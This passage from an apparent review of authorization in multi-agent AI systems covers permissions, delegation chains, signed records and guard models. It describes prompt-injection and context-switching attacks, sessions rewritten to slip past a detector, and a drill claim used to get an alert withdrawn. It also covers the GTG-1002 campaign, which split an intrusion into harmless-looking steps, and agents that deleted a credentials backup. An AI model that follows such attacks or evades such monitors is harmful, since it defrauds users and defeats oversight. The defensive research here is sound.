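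The experiment used 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, read text that tried to divert them from the user's task. They made 2,054 requests outside their permissions. The service with broad permissions carried out 1,649 of these, and the rest failed for different reasons. Although the models were equally compromised in every case, the services with narrow permissions carried out none of these requests and refused no permitted ones.

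As Hagverdiyev points out, correctly enforced permissions should produce a result of zero. He supplied those permissions himself, so the experiment doesn't show that software could derive them from a user's words. Each model had one chance to continue after a refusal. Qwen3 4B always continued safely, but Mistral 7B did so in 54% of cases. The test didn't measure whether either model completed the user's task.

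In an earlier pilot, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice, which is closer to the invoice example. The permission specified the action and the resource but not the number of payments.

### Training the main agent to grant less

In a hierarchy, the main agent often decides what each sub-agent may access. If it grants too little, the sub-agent can't finish its task, which is why the Chain defence in *MasDrift* left so much work unfinished. *From Procedures to Permissions* (November 2026) describes a way to train models to choose these permissions better.

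The researchers used Skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and reference files that teach an agent a procedure. They generated tasks from the Skills, along with step-by-step solutions that listed the files and tools each step needed. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, followed the steps and gave sub-agents matching permissions. It then judged the resulting 4,413 recordings and kept 2,871. GPT-6 Sol judged a sample of 100, and its verdicts matched GLM-5.2's on 91%. The researchers removed the written steps before training, so the trained model had to work out the permissions from the task alone.

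They tested the result on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark for managing sub-agents.

| Model | Precision of tool permissions | Precision of file permissions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before | 59.9% | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, after | 73.3% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before | 48.1% | 21.7% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after | 57.3% | 43.9% | 45.0% |

In one case, sub-agents had to examine satellite images, survey data and a legal document about a disputed boundary. The original model gave the image-analysis sub-agent a whole folder and three tools, while the trained model gave it three files and permission to read them. The trained model completed all five rounds of the task, one more than the original.

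Narrower permissions and better results can evidently go together. But precision normally means the share of granted access that the work needed, so even the larger model would still grant a good deal of unnecessary file access. The study also didn't test attacks. Training like this could help a main agent propose permissions, but ordinary code would still have to enforce them and stop the main agent from granting more than the user allowed.

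### When the permission itself is wrong

The main objection to all these designs is that a model or a person still has to interpret the request. PAuth and IntentCap use a model for part of this, and AgentCap relies on a developer. If the interpretation is wrong, ordinary code will enforce the wrong permissions.

Surapani and colleagues raise this objection to PAuth, and add that a manipulated prompt might lead to a broader slice than the user intended. Sharma and colleagues consider ambiguity a separate problem, because OAuth grants too much even when the request is clear. That is a good argument against OAuth, but it doesn't help with unclear requests.

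Sharma and colleagues also expect translation errors to be mostly harmless, because a faulty rule could do harm only if it happened to match the attacker's amount and account number. Otherwise, the mismatch would only prompt a question. This reasoning holds for random errors but less well for plausible misreadings. If the bank's model and the agent both take "the other one" to mean supplier B, the faulty rule will match the agent's call.

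One of the published slices seems to contain a mistake, though a safe one. A user who has moved house gives the agent the new landlord's account number and asks it to update the standing orders. The slice allows a change only to a standing order that already pays the new landlord, but after a move the existing order would normally still pay the old one. The bank would then find nothing to update and would ask the user. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and judged them correct. The test account may have contained a suitable order, but the example shows how easily a reviewer could miss such an error.

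*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that several minimal sets of permissions may each be enough for a task, with no standard rule for choosing among them. For example, an agent could deliver a report by emailing a colleague or by writing to a shared folder. Neither permission includes the other, and they carry different risks. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

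Vague requests are harder still. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asks four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files are rubbish, but another is a backup of login credentials, and three of the four agents deleted it. A model that wrote a permission for "tidy this folder" might make the same mistake, but writing the permission first would let the user see the list of files before the agent deleted anything.

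Interpreting the task early also keeps most hostile text away from PAuth's translation model, which reads the task before the agent opens any web pages or documents. Sharma and colleagues conclude that nobody can launch a prompt injection against the model. This seems too strong, because the model also reads tool descriptions from every connected service, and a hostile service could hide instructions in its tool descriptions.

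Rules written by people can be wrong too. AgentCap's analysis tool found that no agent could obtain permission to delete a customer, because the rule's requirements contradicted each other. Software can detect a contradiction like that more easily than a permission that is valid but too broad.

The objection is therefore strong for vague requests but much weaker for precise ones. Code can check a payee and amount without much interpretation if the user has stated them. Otherwise, asking the user is usually safer than having a better model guess.

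### Fixed rules and a second model

Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model to make this judgement for each risky action. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November. The handbook also reports that running the main agent in auto mode overrides a sub-agent's own permission mode, so a developer can't use that setting to make one sub-agent stricter than the rest.

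Anthropic designed the check with two stages. A quick filter allows or blocks an action, and a slower stage reconsiders only blocked actions.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage greatly reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. Some of these misses occurred because the user had approved a similar action earlier, which is the error a context-switching attack tries to cause. Anthropic tried to correct these misses by changing the model's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

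At a mistaken-refusal rate of 0.4%, an agent that made 100 harmless but checked actions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one mistaken refusal, if errors were independent. Claude can usually try another approach after a refusal, and auto mode turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The 0.4% rate can't be compared directly with AgentCap's figures, which count lost tasks instead of refused actions.

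A model may still be a better judge than a tired person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. Of the testers, 13.6% rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 prompts. They were working in a test environment, where people may take less care than with their own projects, and the figures come from the company that sells the product. Spotting a destructive command is also easier than deciding whether an approval for one supplier covers another.

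Outside tests have been less favourable. *Ajar* (2026), a study of several agent defences, found that auto mode allowed every call when the instruction to make it appeared in the user's input. This is reasonable if the user gave the instruction, but a sub-agent's user message normally comes from another agent. A second-hand account, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, reports a stress test in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 others. Some of the missed actions were ones that auto mode doesn't send to its checking model, but it reportedly also missed 70% of the excessive actions that it does send.

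Other guard models vary widely. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether they change their verdict between paired cases that differ only in authorisation. In one part of the study, three models judged both cases correctly in 4, 20 and 23 of 24 pairs. Ordinary code could easily judge such pairs correctly if somebody had written the authorisation in a form it could read.

A system can combine both kinds of check. Auto mode already applies most of the user's own permission rules before calling the model, and Anthropic designed the model never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Fixed rules suit actions with a few clear fields, such as payments, deletions and messages. A model is more useful for open-ended work, such as running unfamiliar commands, where nobody could list every acceptable action in advance.

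### The invoice example with a lease

Suppose the payment service uses leases like IntentCap's. The user's second request names both the payee and the amount, so it supports a lease for one payment. Making that payment uses up the lease.

On the fourth request, "Pay the other one too", the model proposes a payment of 900 to supplier B. The checker looks for the source of each field:

| Field | Proposed value | Source | Result |
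|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Make a payment | The user's message | Accepted |
| Number of payments | One | The user's message | Accepted |
| Payee | Supplier B | An invoice | Rejected |
| Amount | 900 | An invoice | Rejected |

An invoice may not choose the payee or the amount, so the payment can't go ahead until the user confirms both.

The model might instead take "the other one" to mean supplier A and cite the user's second message as the source of the payee and amount. Those are the user's own words, so both fields would appear to have the right source. Even if the checker marks the old lease as used, the model could propose a new one from the same words. The software must therefore also record that the approval itself has been used, or accept only the latest message as a source of authority.

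The user could avoid being asked a question by writing "Pay supplier B's invoice in full", which permits whatever amount is on the invoice. But if supplier B's corrected invoice for 9,000 arrived before the payment, the check would allow a payment of 9,000. Adding "up to 1,000" would still allow the original payment but block the larger one.

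## Signed records of delegation across several agents

The lease in the invoice example works because the checker can identify which words came from the user. A payment service at the end of a longer chain often can't. The user writes to the orchestrator, the orchestrator instructs the finance sub-agent, and the finance sub-agent calls the service, which may belong to another company. The service can identify its immediate caller from a login or a signature, but neither shows what the user allowed two steps earlier.

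Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, calls keeping limits intact along such a chain "authorization propagation". Tallam argues that it would remain a problem even if no agent could be fooled by hostile text. The evidence is three faults in a business AI platform, none of which involved an attacker. In one, a gateway failed to tie a user's session to a particular workspace and silently gave it a wider scope. In another, the software reported that a user had entered a workspace although it hadn't applied the workspace's limits. In the third, the platform verified which extension was calling but not whether anyone had tampered with the extension's software.

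The first two faults resemble the handoff that dropped "read only". Both happened in ordinary software, so a better language model wouldn't have prevented them. The engineers fixed both by making the request fail whenever the software couldn't apply the limits. Three faults from one platform don't show how common the problem is.

Developers mostly have to build such protection themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found no built-in limits on delegation in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, three widely used frameworks for building agents. They credit MCP's July 2026 rules with restricting each token to one server, but those rules don't narrow authority at each handoff or record who delegated to whom. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product to fill this gap. They tested only LangGraph and judged the others from their code or specification.

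OAuth's Token Exchange extension lets a service swap one token for another while recording who is acting for whom. *Bounded Agents* points out that recording each handoff doesn't narrow the authority being passed on. For example, a complete and accurate record could show that the user allowed one agent to read invoices and that the next agent received permission to pay them.

### Attenuation and the user's original limits

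Attenuation, the rule that delegated authority may narrow but never widen, has a simple mathematical form. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, treats a privilege as a pair (o, r), where o is an operation and r is the resource it acts on. C₀ is the set of privileges the user selects for one request, and Cᵢ is the set available at step i of the chain. Attenuation requires that

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

which means that every privilege at one step was also available at the step before. If this holds at every step up to step n, then

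Cₙ ⊆ C₀

Under origin-bounded authority, the last agent can't do anything that the user didn't allow at the start. No later agent can regain a privilege dropped along the way, as with the Chain defence in *MasDrift*.

Gallo adds the condition that each step must carry evidence, called a Proof of Relationship, that it continues the step before it. A chain has Proof-of-Continuity if every step meets both conditions.

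The extra condition matters for context switching because the user's four requests start four separate chains. The chain for the second request contains a payment of 400 to supplier A, while the chain for the lunch invitation contains no payment. If the mail sub-agent asks the finance sub-agent to pay the restaurant a deposit, the request therefore fails because it belongs to the lunch chain, even if the finance sub-agent holds a valid payment permission from another chain.

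This also covers the case Siu and colleagues' definition missed, in which the user has the right to pay supplier B but hasn't authorised this payment. Like them, Gallo first defines a confused deputy by the user's general rights, but then refines the definition to compare the action with C₀, the authority behind the particular request. A payment to supplier B fails that test unless the user included it in C₀.

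C₀ contains everything the user may cause, including actions she cannot perform directly. For example, a customer has no access to her bank's internal systems, but she can authorise a payment that a payment gateway carries out with its own access. An agent can also act on its own behalf, as Hardy's compiler did when it wrote its usage statistics. Such an action starts a new chain whose C₀ is the agent's own privileges.

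Gallo acknowledges that this exception is a weak point, because the model has no rule for when an agent may start its own chain. A confused finance sub-agent could treat the restaurant deposit as its own business and pay it with its standing credential. This would not break the attenuation rule, because no set in the user's chain would have grown. Gallo relies on the enforcement software to distinguish the two kinds of action.

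Gallo also proves that no valid chain can contain a confused deputy, but this follows almost directly from the definition of a valid chain, which rules them out. Another proof, more useful in practice, shows that a check that reads only the credential and the requested action must give the same answer to two identical actions from different requests. To tell them apart, the check has to read something specific to the request, such as a task identifier or a single-use number.

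The formal model is simpler than a real hierarchy in several ways. It describes a single line of agents, but delegation can branch and merge, as Surapani and colleagues note. It doesn't specify what happens to work already under way when the user withdraws a permission. It also doesn't distinguish permission for one payment of 400 from permission for several, because a set records only whether something belongs to it.

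Deciding whether one permission is narrower than another can also be hard. Permission to pay supplier A up to 300 is clearly narrower than permission to pay the same supplier up to 400. It is less clear whether permission to share a report includes permission to email it to an outside accountant. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that attenuation needs an ordering of scopes, and that each field of work needs its own. Software can't enforce "never widen" until somebody has written that ordering.

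### A reimbursement that passes through four agents

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a prototype that tests some of these ideas on Agent2Agent, the protocol whose sessions the malicious research assistant exploited. The prototype handles a fictional medical reimbursement with four participants. A client starts the request. The patient's agent sets the terms, including the maximum amount, the beneficiary and the treatment. The hospital's agent validates the claim and passes it to the insurer's agent, which makes the decision.

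The insurer's agent receives two separate kinds of evidence:

- **Evidence about the current caller.** The hospital's agent signs each new request with its own private key. The signature covers the sender, the receiver, the text, the main attached data and a number that works only once.
- **Evidence about inherited authority.** Another record travels along the chain. It contains a fingerprint of the patient's terms, the list of agents so far, a period of validity and its own single-use number.

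The insurer's agent checks each kind, then checks that they are consistent with each other. For instance, the terms it received must match the fingerprint, and the list of agents must end with the insurer.

The request and the authorisation each need a single-use number because every handoff creates a new request. A context switch can result in a hospital agent attaching an old authorisation to a newly signed request. The request's number would be new, but the insurer's agent would reject the request because it had already received the authorisation's number.

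Donno and colleagues tried 15 attacks on the prototype, which rejected 14. The attacks included impersonating the sender, changing the request's text, altering each of five terms, inserting an extra agent, replaying old messages and using an expired authorisation. They repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, and the prototype rejected all 500 attempts, as one would expect from deterministic code.

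The attack that succeeded took the permissions the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent and added one for approving the reimbursement. The software checked that the expected agents appeared in the expected order but never compared the permissions at one step with those at the next, so it recorded the delegation without enforcing attenuation. The researchers tested this check on its own, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could have made the same change to a complete request.

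### The shared key

An insider could do something worse. In a separate experiment, Donno and colleagues let the hospital's agent act dishonestly:

1. It received an authorisation for at most EUR 120.
2. It changed the maximum to EUR 9,000 and recalculated the fingerprint of the terms.
3. It added its own legitimate entry to the list of agents and calculated a new tag to protect the record.
4. It signed a new request to the insurer with its own genuine key.

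The request passed every check. The weakness is in the message authentication code that protects the inherited authority, which uses the same secret key to create and verify tags. Only copies of one server held the key for `requestState`, but here every component that creates or verifies the evidence shares one key, so a valid tag shows only that one of them created it. The score of 14 out of 15 does not include this attack, which is more serious than the one counted as a failure.

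If the patient's agent signed the terms with a private key of its own, the others could verify them without being able to change them. But a fixed signature doesn't by itself let the hospital pass on a narrower permission. Donno and colleagues mention macaroons, a kind of token designed for this, as one alternative. The issuer calculates a tag with a secret key k, and each new limit replaces the tag:

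t₀ = HMAC(k, permission)

t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "at most 120")

t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "only for this claim")

Each agent passes on the permission, the limits and only the latest tag. The next agent can use that tag to add a limit, but can't work backwards to remove one. If the hospital's agent adds "at most 9,000", the limit of 120 still applies. The issuer, which knows k, can verify the whole series by recalculating it.

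As Gallo points out, anyone who holds a macaroon can use it for any request that its limits don't rule out. To prevent context switching, restricting a macaroon to a single claim is therefore as important as limiting the amount. An orchestrator with several unrestricted macaroons could use the wrong one.

Dantuluri and Sundi take a more centralised approach, in which a broker issues a new, narrower token at every handoff and only the broker holds the secret key. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions with such a token, compared with all 8,100 when it inherited one broad credential. The size of the difference mostly reflects the simulation's setup, since the broker restricts each agent to its task by design. The broker also has to process every handoff, and competing companies may not agree on who should run it.

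In AgentCap, as Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe it, the delegating agent signs each handoff without needing the broker. The gateway then works back from the last agent to the original token. At every step, it checks that the signature is valid, that the permission became narrower, and that no one has withdrawn it. These checks include the comparison that was missing from the reimbursement prototype. The gateway doesn't reuse earlier results, so a chain that was valid a minute ago may now fail.

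An attacker who steals a sub-agent's private key can falsely claim that the orchestrator delegated a task to that sub-agent. If the record needs only the sub-agent's signature, the claim looks valid. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three kinds of record and finds that only the one that also requires the delegating party's signature prevents this forgery. Even two signatures don't show that the task was harmless or that the user wanted it.

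The full set of checks in the reimbursement prototype took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, excluding the network, and increased the message from about 0.5 to 3.9 kilobytes. The delay is small compared with the time a language model needs to answer. A bigger obstacle to using the design elsewhere may be that all the participants knew the path in advance. An orchestrator that chooses its sub-agents as it goes can't give the insurer a list of the agents to expect.

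### Four ways to lose the facts behind a permission

The reimbursement prototype protects one record as it moves between agents. In a larger system, a request may also pass through a memory store, a policy check and software that translates it into another format. In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) argue that the whole system can fail even when each of these parts works correctly. They call it a "security-context discontinuity" when a fact needed to justify an action goes missing, weakens, changes without authorisation or goes out of date between one check and the next.

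They describe four kinds of failure, all of which can occur in the invoice example:

| Failure | What happens | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | A step drops a fact that a later decision needs | The handoff omits "read only" |
| Amplification | A step adds authority that nobody granted | "Approved a payment" becomes "approved payments" |
| Rebinding | An approval moves to a different person, task, value or action | The approval for supplier A supports a payment to supplier B |
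| Staleness or replay | An expired, withdrawn or used permission works again | Supplier A receives the 400 twice |

A context-switching attack mainly relies on rebinding, because the approval is genuine and may still be current. Truncation often makes this possible. If a summary leaves out the payee, approvals for supplier A and supplier B both become "user approved payment". Zheng and Yang prove that if a decision depends on a missing fact, no later check can reliably make that decision from the remaining text. The check must either refuse or recover the fact from a trustworthy record.

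### One payment from grant to permit

Their system, Continuity, carries that record with the request. Suppose an agent wants to pay 5,000 cents from account 17 to "merchant 9". This name is an alias, a short label that stands for the merchant's real bank account. The amount comes from an invoice. The payment passes through these steps:

1. **Root grant.** A trusted issuer signs a statement of the user's authority. It names the user, the agent and the task, and sets the allowed tools, the limits on particular values and an expiry time. In one of the paper's examples, the amount may be anything from 1 to 1,000,000 cents.
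2. **First record.** A trusted entry point signs the proposed payment. A separate signed list shows where each value came from.
3. **Release of the amount.** Since the amount came from an outside document, a trusted validator must sign a release for it. The release allows this exact value from this invoice to fill the amount field for this task. The paper's example accepts only amounts up to 20,000 cents.
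4. **Memory and policy.** A memory component must preserve the protected facts. A policy gateway then checks that the payment follows current policy. Each signs a receipt with fingerprints of what it received and what it passed on.
5. **Translation.** An adapter replaces "merchant 9" with the real bank account and supplies a statement from a trusted directory that the two correspond.
6. **Permit.** Ordinary code, called the verifier, checks the whole record. If everything is valid, it issues a permit for exactly this payment.
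7. **Payment.** The payment service checks the permit against the actual caller, the exact action, the current policy, the expiry time and any withdrawals. It marks the permit as used and makes the payment.

The permit covers one use. If the connection fails and the agent tries again, an additional identifier lets the service recognise the retry and return the first result instead of paying twice. To do this, the service must keep a reliable record of used permits.

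Zheng and Yang assume that an attacker completely controls the language model. The model can therefore propose anything at the start, but none of its explanations count as evidence.

### A valid signature on the wrong account

Signatures at every step aren't enough, because a compromised component can still sign. Suppose the policy gateway approves a payment to the alias "merchant 9". An attacker who has taken over the adapter can replace the alias with their own bank account and sign the result.

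The signature is genuine because the adapter did produce that result. A list of permitted tools wouldn't stop the payment either, because the operation is still an ordinary transfer. If the system issued its permit at this point, based only on the final request, the permit would match the attacker's account.

Continuity instead checks the relationship between the two values:

M(v_in, v_out, w) = true

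Here, v_in is the alias, v_out is the account, and w is the directory's signed statement. The check passes only if the statement connects that alias to that account, for this user and task. The adapter can't forge the statement because it doesn't have the directory's key. The verifier also does its own comparison of the request before and after each step, so a component can't hide a change by leaving it out of its receipt.

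Forbidding every change would be simpler, but then no payment to an alias could go through.

"The other one" in the invoice example is also a kind of alias. The orchestrator replaces it with supplier B and 900, and the finance sub-agent receives only those values. No directory can confirm what the user meant by the phrase, so the nearest equivalent to the signed statement would be the user's confirmation of the payee and amount.

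### The conformance tests

Zheng and Yang devised 32 classes of fault, such as a dropped source, a widened delegation or a replayed permit. They applied each to email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents, with 20 variations each time:

32 × 4 × 20 = 2,560 attacks

They also included 700 harmless tasks and 200 ambiguous ones, in which an outside value had no release. They ran everything on Continuity and six simpler configurations.

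| Configuration | Attacks with a harmful effect | Ambiguous tasks referred for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100% | 0% |
| List of permitted tools | 100% | 0% |
| Policy check at the gateway | 96.9% | 0% |
| Policy and source checks at the gateway | 84.4% | 100% |
| Permit for the exact final action | 81.3% | 0% |
| Gateway checks and a permit for the exact final action | 65.6% | 100% |
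| Continuity | 0% | 100% |

Every configuration completed all the harmless tasks. The strongest of the simpler configurations had a careful check at the gateway and another at the end, but it still failed in 65.6% of attacks, largely because it didn't verify what the adapter had done in between.

As Zheng and Yang say, these are deterministic conformance tests and do not estimate how often real attacks would succeed. The tests used no language model. The software created each faulty request directly and checked whether the system enforced its own rules. Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, designed the faults, the defence and the weaker systems in the comparison.

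The tests are also closer to 32 separate checks than to 2,560 independent attacks. The figure of 65.6% is 21 out of 32 fault classes, and the other percentages also match whole numbers of classes, so the 20 variations apparently never changed the result. They changed only details such as names and amounts.

Removing one protection at a time helps show what each contributes. Of the 128 combinations of fault and domain, 24 became harmful again without records of where each value came from. Ignoring the rules for what each component may change also made 24 harmful again. Removing protection against replay had this effect on eight combinations, and removing the rule against wider delegation had it on four. Turning off a separate check that authority never increases had it on none, because other checks caught the same faults. These numbers depend on which faults the researchers included, so they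 don't show which protection matters most in practice.

Checking the record took a median of 4.21 milliseconds, and the full path from the first step to the simulated action took 7.17 milliseconds. These times exclude the language model, the network and permanent storage. The record grew from about 12 kilobytes with three steps to 49 kilobytes with 20, because it contained a full signed copy of the request from every stage.

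### What has to be trusted

Continuity is designed to tolerate a compromised language model, but the protection still depends on other parts of the system.

| What the attacker controls | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The language model | It can propose any payment, but can't produce the evidence to support it |
| The adapter's key | It can sign a false account number, but can't forge the directory's statement |
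| The directory | It can connect "merchant 9" to the wrong account, and the payment goes through |
| The key of the root-grant issuer | It can create excessive grants until somebody revokes the key |
| A route to the bank that doesn't require a permit | It can avoid every check |

The last row is probably the easiest to overlook. A company might protect its payment tool but forget that the agent can also open the bank's website in a browser. An attacker doesn't need to forge anything if the browser is already logged in.

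The verifier also relies on a complete list of what the language model read. It can confirm that nobody has altered the list, but not that the surrounding software included every document. Zheng and Yang didn't connect the prototype to a working agent, so they haven't tested how easy it would be to collect this information.

### When the root grant is wrong

All these designs protect the authority granted at the start. If that root grant misstates what the user wanted, the rest of the system will pass the mistake on to the payment service. Zheng and Yang acknowledge that someone may approve a misleading request and that a valid grant may authorise an unwise action.

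Suppose the orchestrator interprets "Pay the other one too" as an instruction to pay supplier B 900, when the user meant a different bill. It requests a grant with those terms, and the issuer signs it without asking the user. The agents then pass on the payee and amount unchanged, and the payment service receives a valid single-use permit. Attenuation doesn't help, because the grant itself allows the mistaken payment. An investigator might later take the unbroken series of signatures as proof that the user had approved the payment.

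A grant can also be accurate but too broad. If it used the example limit of 1,000,000 cents and didn't name a payee, it would cover both the 900 for supplier B and the corrected invoice for 9,000. The separate limit of 20,000 cents on amounts from outside documents would block both, but also the original payment of 400 if that figure came from the invoice. No single limit would suit every payment, so the grant needs to state the terms of the particular task.

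After a change of topic, the software also has to decide which grant the next request belongs to. Suppose it files "Pay the other one too", meaning supplier B, under the grant for supplier A. The payment would be blocked if that grant named supplier A as the payee, but a grant that said only "pay invoices" would allow it, and all the signatures would still be valid.

It is safest to settle the terms before the issuer signs, using a confirmation outside the conversation like the one Palo Alto Networks recommends. The software could also store the user's original message with the grant, so that an investigator could compare "Pay the other one too" with the signed terms.

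## Attacks spread over many requests and the limits of checks without memory

A signed grant can establish whether one payment is allowed, but a series of allowed payments can still do harm. Suppose the finance sub-agent may pay approved suppliers up to 100 at a time, and the user wants it to spend no more than 500 a month. An attacker gets it to make ten payments of 90 in one month. A check that covers only the current request allows each payment because it is under 100, so the sub-agent spends 900.

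To enforce the monthly limit, the check needs the amount already spent, S, as well as the new amount, a:

allow if a ≤ 100 and S + a ≤ 500

| Payment | Already spent | Total if allowed | Limit of 100 per request | Total limit of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 90 | Passes | Passes |
| 5th | 360 | 450 | Passes | Passes |
| 6th | 450 | 540 | Passes | Fails |
| 10th | 450 | 540 | Passes | Fails |

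The sixth payment and the four after it all fail, because refused payments don't add to the total. The attacker still gets 450, so the rule limits the loss without preventing it.

A more sophisticated check of each request wouldn't help, because the tenth request is the same as the first. A check based only on the request itself must allow both or refuse both.

If the service keeps a separate total for each session, the attacker can make five payments, start a new session and make five more. If two sub-agents both read the total when it is 360, each will treat another 90 as within the limit, and together they will bring it to 540. The service therefore has to check and update the total in one indivisible step.

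### A benchmark of attacks across sessions

A running total works only for harm that can be added up. Many attacks instead combine different steps, such as finding a file, summarising it and sending the summary to an outsider. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents a benchmark of 26 such attacks. In one, someone who appears to be an engineer asks an agent about its data sources, then about a configuration file, and several sessions later asks it to send an encoded summary of that file to an outside address.

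Each attack targets an agent that has one of seven roles, such as customer support or financial advice, and written rules about what it must never do. A typical attack scenario has about 25 sessions, but only about four messages belong to the attack. The benchmark also has 14 scenarios of ordinary work and 14 of harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals that ends with a request to "also approve" one more. A language model wrote the conversations from hand-written plans.

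Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first version of the benchmark turned out not to need memory, because a detector that read one session at a time caught all 26 attacks. Claude Opus 4.7 then rewrote the suspicious sessions until that detector stopped objecting, while keeping details such as file paths and web addresses. It succeeded with 90 of 113 sessions. This left 12 attacks that no single session revealed. (The paper also says that the rewriting fully cleared 14 attacks, but its results fit 12.)

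| Detector | What it could read | Original attacks caught | Rewritten attacks caught | False alarms on ordinary work | False alarms on attack-like work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single session | One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | Every user message, in order | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Filtered memory | Up to 50 messages that fit the agent's role least well | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

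The detector with the full log caught slightly fewer attacks than the one with no memory, even though the longest log filled only 15% of the model's context window. Azarafrooz blames dilution, where a few suspicious messages get lost among many harmless ones. In six of the rewritten attacks, the single-session detector found a suspicious session but the full-log detector raised no alarm.

The filtered memory compares each message with examples of what the agent's role permits, whereas Holder and Sadler's topic-change detector compares messages with one another. The memory keeps a message if it differs from the examples by more than a threshold, and merges the most similar messages when it holds more than 50. No attack scenario in the original set had more than 40 messages, so the 50-message limit probably didn't affect these results. The filter or the detector's different instructions may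 have helped, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

The filtered memory also had only a small lead on the attacks that require memory to detect. Of the 12 attacks that no single session revealed, it caught six and the full log caught five. Of the other 14, it caught 13 and the full log caught eight.

All three detectors missed five of the rewritten attacks. These included one that passed a harmful task through a sub-agent, one in which several agents quietly cooperated, and one that led gradually to a financial transaction. Those three attacks are the closest in the benchmark to a context-switching attack on a hierarchy.

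The samples are small, and Azarafrooz describes every figure as directional. For example, zero false alarms in 14 scenarios is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 19%. The detectors and the rewriter came from the same family of models, and Azarafrooz's company, Intrinsec AI, publishes a plugin based on a similar filtering method.

A detector that reads old messages can be attacked through them. In some scenarios, messages that look harmless separately form an instruction to the detector when the log joins them. In others, the attacker adds a final session to claim that everything was an authorised drill and ask for the alert to be withdrawn. If the detector withdraws it, the benchmark counts the attack as missed.

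### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Ratopati's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks*, the group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies.

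According to Azarafrooz's summary of Anthropic's report, the AI carried out roughly 80% to 90% of the intrusion. The attackers divided the work into steps that each looked harmless, and convinced the AI that it was doing authorised security testing across many sessions and sub-agents.

The attackers in this case were the users, and the agent did what they wanted, so it was not a confused deputy like the one in the invoice example. A ledger of their approvals would have shown that they approved everything. They presumably also controlled the computers running Claude Code, so they could have removed any check installed there. The provider was better placed to connect the steps, but to do that it has to keep and compare its customers' requests.

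### Labels on files that outlast a session

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found that attacks often succeed when harmless-looking files carry parts of the attack between sessions and the safety monitor can't trace where those files came from. They propose "provenance lineage tagging", in which the file store would record who wrote each file, why and under what restrictions, for use in later checks. A file made from two others would need to keep the history of both, or an attacker could remove a label by having the agent summarize the file.

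Lin and colleagues only outline the remedy, but Liao, Pan and colleagues tested a system with a similar aim in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026). In their attacks, the attacker controls two Skills, which are packages of instructions and code. In one example, the first Skill makes the agent add a request for an extra upload to a summary of customer records. In a later session, the second Skill tells the agent to carry out any requests in the summary, and the agent sends a copy to the attacker as well as to the customer support portal the user named.

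The SkillRelayGuard defence intervenes at two points. When the agent reads a file, it restores the record of which Skill the file is associated with and adds a statement that the file's contents can't extend what the user authorised. Before the agent acts, a separate reviewer compares the action with the user's task and the original documents, then gives advice.

SkillRelayGuard reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 69.5% to 10.9% across three agent settings. The share of legitimate tasks completed rose from 79.6% to 87.5%, and the defence used only 4.3% of the tokens. But the agent may ignore the defence's advice, so SkillRelayGuard doesn't enforce a limit the way a payment service can.

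Labels can also fail when an attacker learns something without copying any data. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an attacker who tries a forbidden action, learns from the refusal, and then passes on that information through a permitted action. Suppose a service replies "access denied" for a confidential contract that exists and "not found" for one that doesn't. An agent could find out that a contract with supplier A exists and mention it in the lunch invitation. The invitation would contain none of the contract's text, so a label on the contract wouldn't carry over to the invitation. Giving the same reply in both cases would help, but it would also make honest mistakes harder to diagnose.

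### Rules that need a record

Some authorisation rules can't work at all if the check sees only the request, a valid credential and a fixed policy:

| Rule | What the check has to know | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Single use | Whether the approval has already been used | One approval pays supplier A twice |
| Spending total | How much has already been spent | Ten payments of 90 get through |
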